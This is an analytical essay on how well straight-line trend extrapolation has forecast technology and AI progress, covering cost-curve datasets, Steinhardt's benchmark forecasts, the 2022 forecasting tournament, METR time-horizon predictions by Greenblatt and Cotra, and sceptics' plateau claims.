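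In early 2008 the sequencing centres in the institute's data switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The six yearly changes before then had been fairly regular, with a K of about 0.18, so the random-walk formula would have given a 95% interval of roughly a factor of seven either way. Farmer and Lafond's full series, which includes the switch, has a K of 0.83, the highest of their 53 technologies. A short, steady history can make a forecast look much more reliable than it is. Someone who followed the industry might have done better than the formula, because the first of these machines had been on sale since 2005.

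### Which technologies leave a record

Even the systematic tests are biased towards technologies that kept improving. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any product whose makers gave up after three years.

Farmer and Lafond applied a second filter, removing the 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including petrol, maize and nuclear power. The cost of nuclear electricity in their data had risen by about 13% a year. They applied the filter to each complete series, but a forecaster partway through a series could not have known whether the technology would pass. Their error estimates therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and are probably too small for a new technology. They checked that dropping half of the remaining 53 technologies at random left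 the results much the same, but this check cannot reveal a bias that all 53 share.

The sample is also narrow. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crises raised the cost of making many of them. Only five technologies improved by 30% a year or more: transistors, computer memory, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Noise (K) rose by about 0.76 for each unit of the improvement rate (μ). None of the 53 improved as quickly as METR's time horizon, which grows at a rate of 1.2 on the same scale if it doubles every 207 days, METR's original estimate. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84.

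Nearly all of these series measure cost, because cost is the easiest thing to compare across technologies. But the cost of a given product can keep falling long after the best product has stopped improving. The time horizon and the ECI measure what the best models can do, so they are more like airspeed than the price of a solar module.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records to trace the best available performance of electronic components on 204 measures, such as memory speed. In the 29 measures they studied closely, 78% of the periods of substantial improvement lasted only one year. Over three-year windows that began with such an improvement, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average, though this figure is high partly because every window starts with a jump. If AI ability advances in the same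 way, a single flat or fast year is weak evidence that progress has hit a ceiling or that the trend has steepened.

They also tested whether adding 20 indicators, covering the range of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers, improved on forecasts based on past performance alone. The indicators did not help, which gives some support to relying on the trend. However, this study too selected for progress, because of the 907 measures it considered, it excluded the 185 that had changed by less than a factor of about 1.4.

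## How straight lines and sceptics have done in forecasting AI

Defenders of straight-line forecasts often say that people who extended AI trends in straight lines have been right and sceptics have been wrong. Testing this claim requires forecasts that named a measure, a number and a date in advance. Forecasters have published such forecasts regularly since 2021, mostly for benchmark scores one to three years ahead.

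### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The two best known are MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question.

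At the time, the best model scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt thought their MATH forecast was too high. Minerva, a Google model, reached 50.3% by June 2022, so progress they had expected to take four years took less than one. They also badly underestimated progress on MMLU, but overestimated it on a benchmark of how well vision models resist deliberately altered images.

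The platform limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss. One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have been above their 95th percentile.

Cautious forecasters clearly failed here, but no straight-line extrapolation did better. Another commenter recalled that only two MATH results existed in August 2021, one from GPT-2 and one from GPT-3, too few to establish a trend.

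In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, then scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had combined past trends with specific improvements he expected, such as larger models and better prompting. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. According to a comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, its median for MMLU was 83%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

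Hypermind's forecasters did worse on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out that combining two existing models should already give 74.2%. They had underestimated what AI could do at the time, and a forecaster could avoid that error without any view on exponential growth.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI. Three were about scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading long texts), and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group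 assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. They had not anticipated Minerva when they first forecast MATH scores for 2024, and their 95th percentile was 55%. A score of 69.6% in June 2023 exceeded that a year early. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better partly because they knew about Minerva in time.

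The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The AI results therefore do not show that forecasters generally underestimate technology, or that the more optimistic group is usually right.

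Across the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than they were individually, but there was no evidence that it beat the algorithm either.

This supports using a trend as the default. But individuals also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change at all, which would have done very badly on MATH. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both algorithms benefited from questions about unlikely events that did not happen and quantities that changed slowly. Their overall success on the 38 questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would forecast fast-moving AI benchmarks.

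### Forecasts of 2025 scores

By the end of 2024, forecasters who followed AI closely were doing much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The 421 respondents predicted the best results AI systems would achieve on five benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
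|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents had extra information because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. o3's results raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

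The median forecast was furthest off on Cybench, where Epoch AI suspects that some respondents went by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests. On SWE-bench, some respondents argued that scores usually climb fast through the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores near the benchmark's ceiling.

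The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated how quickly SWE-bench scores would rise. According to a commenter on tdo's post, it implied a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. No model had reached 85% by the end of the year.

Few sceptics took part in the survey, and half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The results show that people who expect rapid progress can forecast benchmarks well, but not that sceptics would have done worse. Respondents who expected this level of AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

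Extending the trend would have given too low a forecast of revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, as they believed it had before. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

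### Greenblatt's and Cotra's time-horizon forecasts

Time horizons offer a more direct test, because several forecasters started from METR's line and then adjusted it. When Greenblatt reviewed his expectations in August 2025, GPT-5 had fallen well short of the eight hours he had thought plausible. METR later put Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12. Models therefore reached eight hours roughly three to six months late, so the faster path was too fast, but by less than it seemed in August.

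Greenblatt responded by cutting his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also thought that much of the recent speed-up might be a one-off gain from o3, and expected horizons to double every 170 days over the next two years, slower than the 135 days he had measured for 2025. Starting from GPT-5, his forecast implies a horizon of about 15 hours by late November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours. Doubling every 135 days would have given about 26 hours.

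Cotra, by contrast, raised the long-run line's forecast for the end of 2026, from just under 20 hours to a median of 24. Her 20th and 80th percentiles, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026 along with the median, were about 15 and 40 hours.

In early March, after METR measured Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that these forecasts already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at that pace horizons would double in under two months. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its confidence interval was so wide, and gave more weight to results on the hardest tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of them at least once. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of 2026, if METR could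 measure that far.

The table compares these forecasts with METR's November measurement. For the end of December, it extends that measurement at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Forecast made | Method | Forecast horizon | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Long-run doubling time of 210 days | 11 hours | Late November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt's 170 days | 15 hours | Late November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
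| August 2025 | Doubling time in 2025, 135 days | 26 hours | Late November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |
| January 2026 | Long-run line | Just under 20 hours | End of 2026 | About 35 hours if the trend holds |
| January 2026 | Cotra's adjusted median | 24 hours (15 to 40) | End of 2026 | About 35 hours if the trend holds |
| March 2026 | Cotra's revision | Over 100 hours | End of 2026 | About 35 hours if the trend holds |

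On these figures, Cotra's January range was more accurate than her revision. The comparison is uncertain because METR's November figure comes from newer, harder tasks. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 75 hours by late November, but METR reported up to 27.

One explanation is that the February measurement was too high, as several of METR's corrections suggest, in which case Cotra's January range was right. Another explanation is that the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones. The horizon on the old scale would then be above her 80th percentile, but still below 100 hours. Cotra was forecasting the longest horizon METR would report. She foresaw that METR would need new tasks, but said she was not thinking too hard about how they would change the measurement.

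Greenblatt slowed his forecast after a few months of disappointing models, and Cotra raised hers after one very strong result. Based on METR's reported figures, both would have been more accurate if they had changed their forecasts less. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but both fit the evidence that METR's measurements of single models are noisy.

Cotra also forecast the best ECI score at the end of 2026. She started from the record at the time, 154, added 15.5 points a year and got 169. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, a score of 166. Cotra's line would have reached 166 in late October, so progress was slightly ahead of it. This line needed no upward adjustment, probably because its slope came from recent years, whereas the long-run horizon line also included the slower growth before 2024.

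### Sceptics who expected progress to stall

Predictions of a plateau are harder to score because many gave no number or date. For example, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a well-known post from spring 2025, objected that METR's line had few points and combined ordinary language models, whose horizons seemed to have levelled off at a few minutes, with reasoning models. In the comments, the author wrote that progress seemed to have been slowing for a couple of years and would stall if that continued. Horizons have since grown to about 18 times the 92 minutes that METR gave for o3 in summer 2025.

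The author later added a note at the top: "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" The author had given the grounds for this change of mind in 2025, saying that it would be a reason to reconsider if METR's results held up. But the author did not say which claims were wrong, and some of them were sound. METR's line predicted a one-month horizon on software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, and the post correctly pointed out that the line did not predict human-level AI by 2030. The author's own estimate for human-level AI, roughly mid-2030 to 2040, could still turn out to be right.

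*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another sceptical essay, described progress as slow and incremental, with moderate improvements from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to o3-mini. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) This description does not fit the acceleration since 2024 that Epoch AI found on three of its four measures. The essay's forecast for 2030 could still be right, even if benchmark scores keep rising quickly.

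Some people who accept the trend also predicted a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* forecast one for 2026 or 2027, but it had not begun by November 2026. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid in February 2026 that implied a ceiling of three to four hours, a specific prediction that clearly failed.

A forecast in August 2025 that time horizons would plateau at GPT-5's level would have been wrong by a factor of 12 within 15 months, far more than METR's usual error bars. Greenblatt's slower line was wrong by less than a factor of two over the same period.

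A writer for the magazine The Argument reviewed 2025 predictions about AI and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done, whether the people who made them liked AI or hated it. Sceptics' public changes of mind are a biased sample of their predictions. A sceptic who doubted that SWE-bench scores would reach 85% by August 2025 was right, so had no reason to publish a correction.

### How strong the record is

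The evidence favours people who expected fast progress to continue, for forecasts of measured scores up to about three years ahead. The evidence is strongest for mathematics, programming and exam questions, where a computer or an answer key can check the result. The people most clearly wrong were the Hypermind forecasters and the superforecasters of 2022, and anyone who expected a near-term plateau.

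But few of these forecasters were tested directly against a straight line. The 2021 MATH forecasters had almost no trend to extend, and the tournament's comparison with trend extrapolation pooled all 38 questions. In 2025 and 2026, most people who made precise forecasts already accepted that AI was improving exponentially and disagreed only about the rate. The best-documented comparisons are therefore between different straight lines, and in some of them the long-run line was less accurate because it predicted slower progress than occurred.

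There are also fewer independent tests than forecasts. Steinhardt's questions and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and Minerva and GPT-4 caused many of the surprises. Reasoning models then raised time horizons and scores on several benchmarks at the same time. Counted generously, forecasters could have underestimated perhaps four separate advances: Minerva, GPT-4, the first reasoning models and the continued gains of 2026. Four are too few to estimate how often a trend departs from a straight line, though they are enough to make repeated predictions of an imminent plateau look poor.

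There is less evidence over longer periods, and it is less favourable to straight-line extrapolation. OpenAI's 2018 trend line for training compute failed within about three years, as critics who calculated the cost of continuing it had expected. METR first published its trend in March 2025, so nobody has yet been able to test a three-year forecast from it.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is weak evidence of who is right about when AI will match people across most work. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting*. Jack Clark, one of its founders, wrote that August that such a system was still on track to be buildable by the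 end of 2026, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*. The forecast period has not ended, and Anthropic did not specify a test that would settle whether it was right.

In January 2026 Cotra put a 10% chance on AI research being almost fully automated by the end of the year. She defined this related milestone more precisely, as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. Missing the milestone would be only weak evidence against her, because she expected it not to happen.

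Tournament participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The superforecasters did worse than the experts at forecasting AI benchmark results, which is some reason to give their 1% less weight. But across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks.

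A benchmark forecast can be correct while models still fall short on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

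Naam derives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes from work inside OpenAI. The horizon extrapolated from ECI scores for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, or 133 times as long. The extrapolation is probably too high, so the true gap is likely to be smaller. Even if the gap were only tenfold, a correct forecast for METR's tasks could be far too optimistic about a company's daily work.

People who expect the same benchmark scores can therefore still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. One crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AI that can do everything people do, so another year of accurate score forecasts would not show which of them is right.
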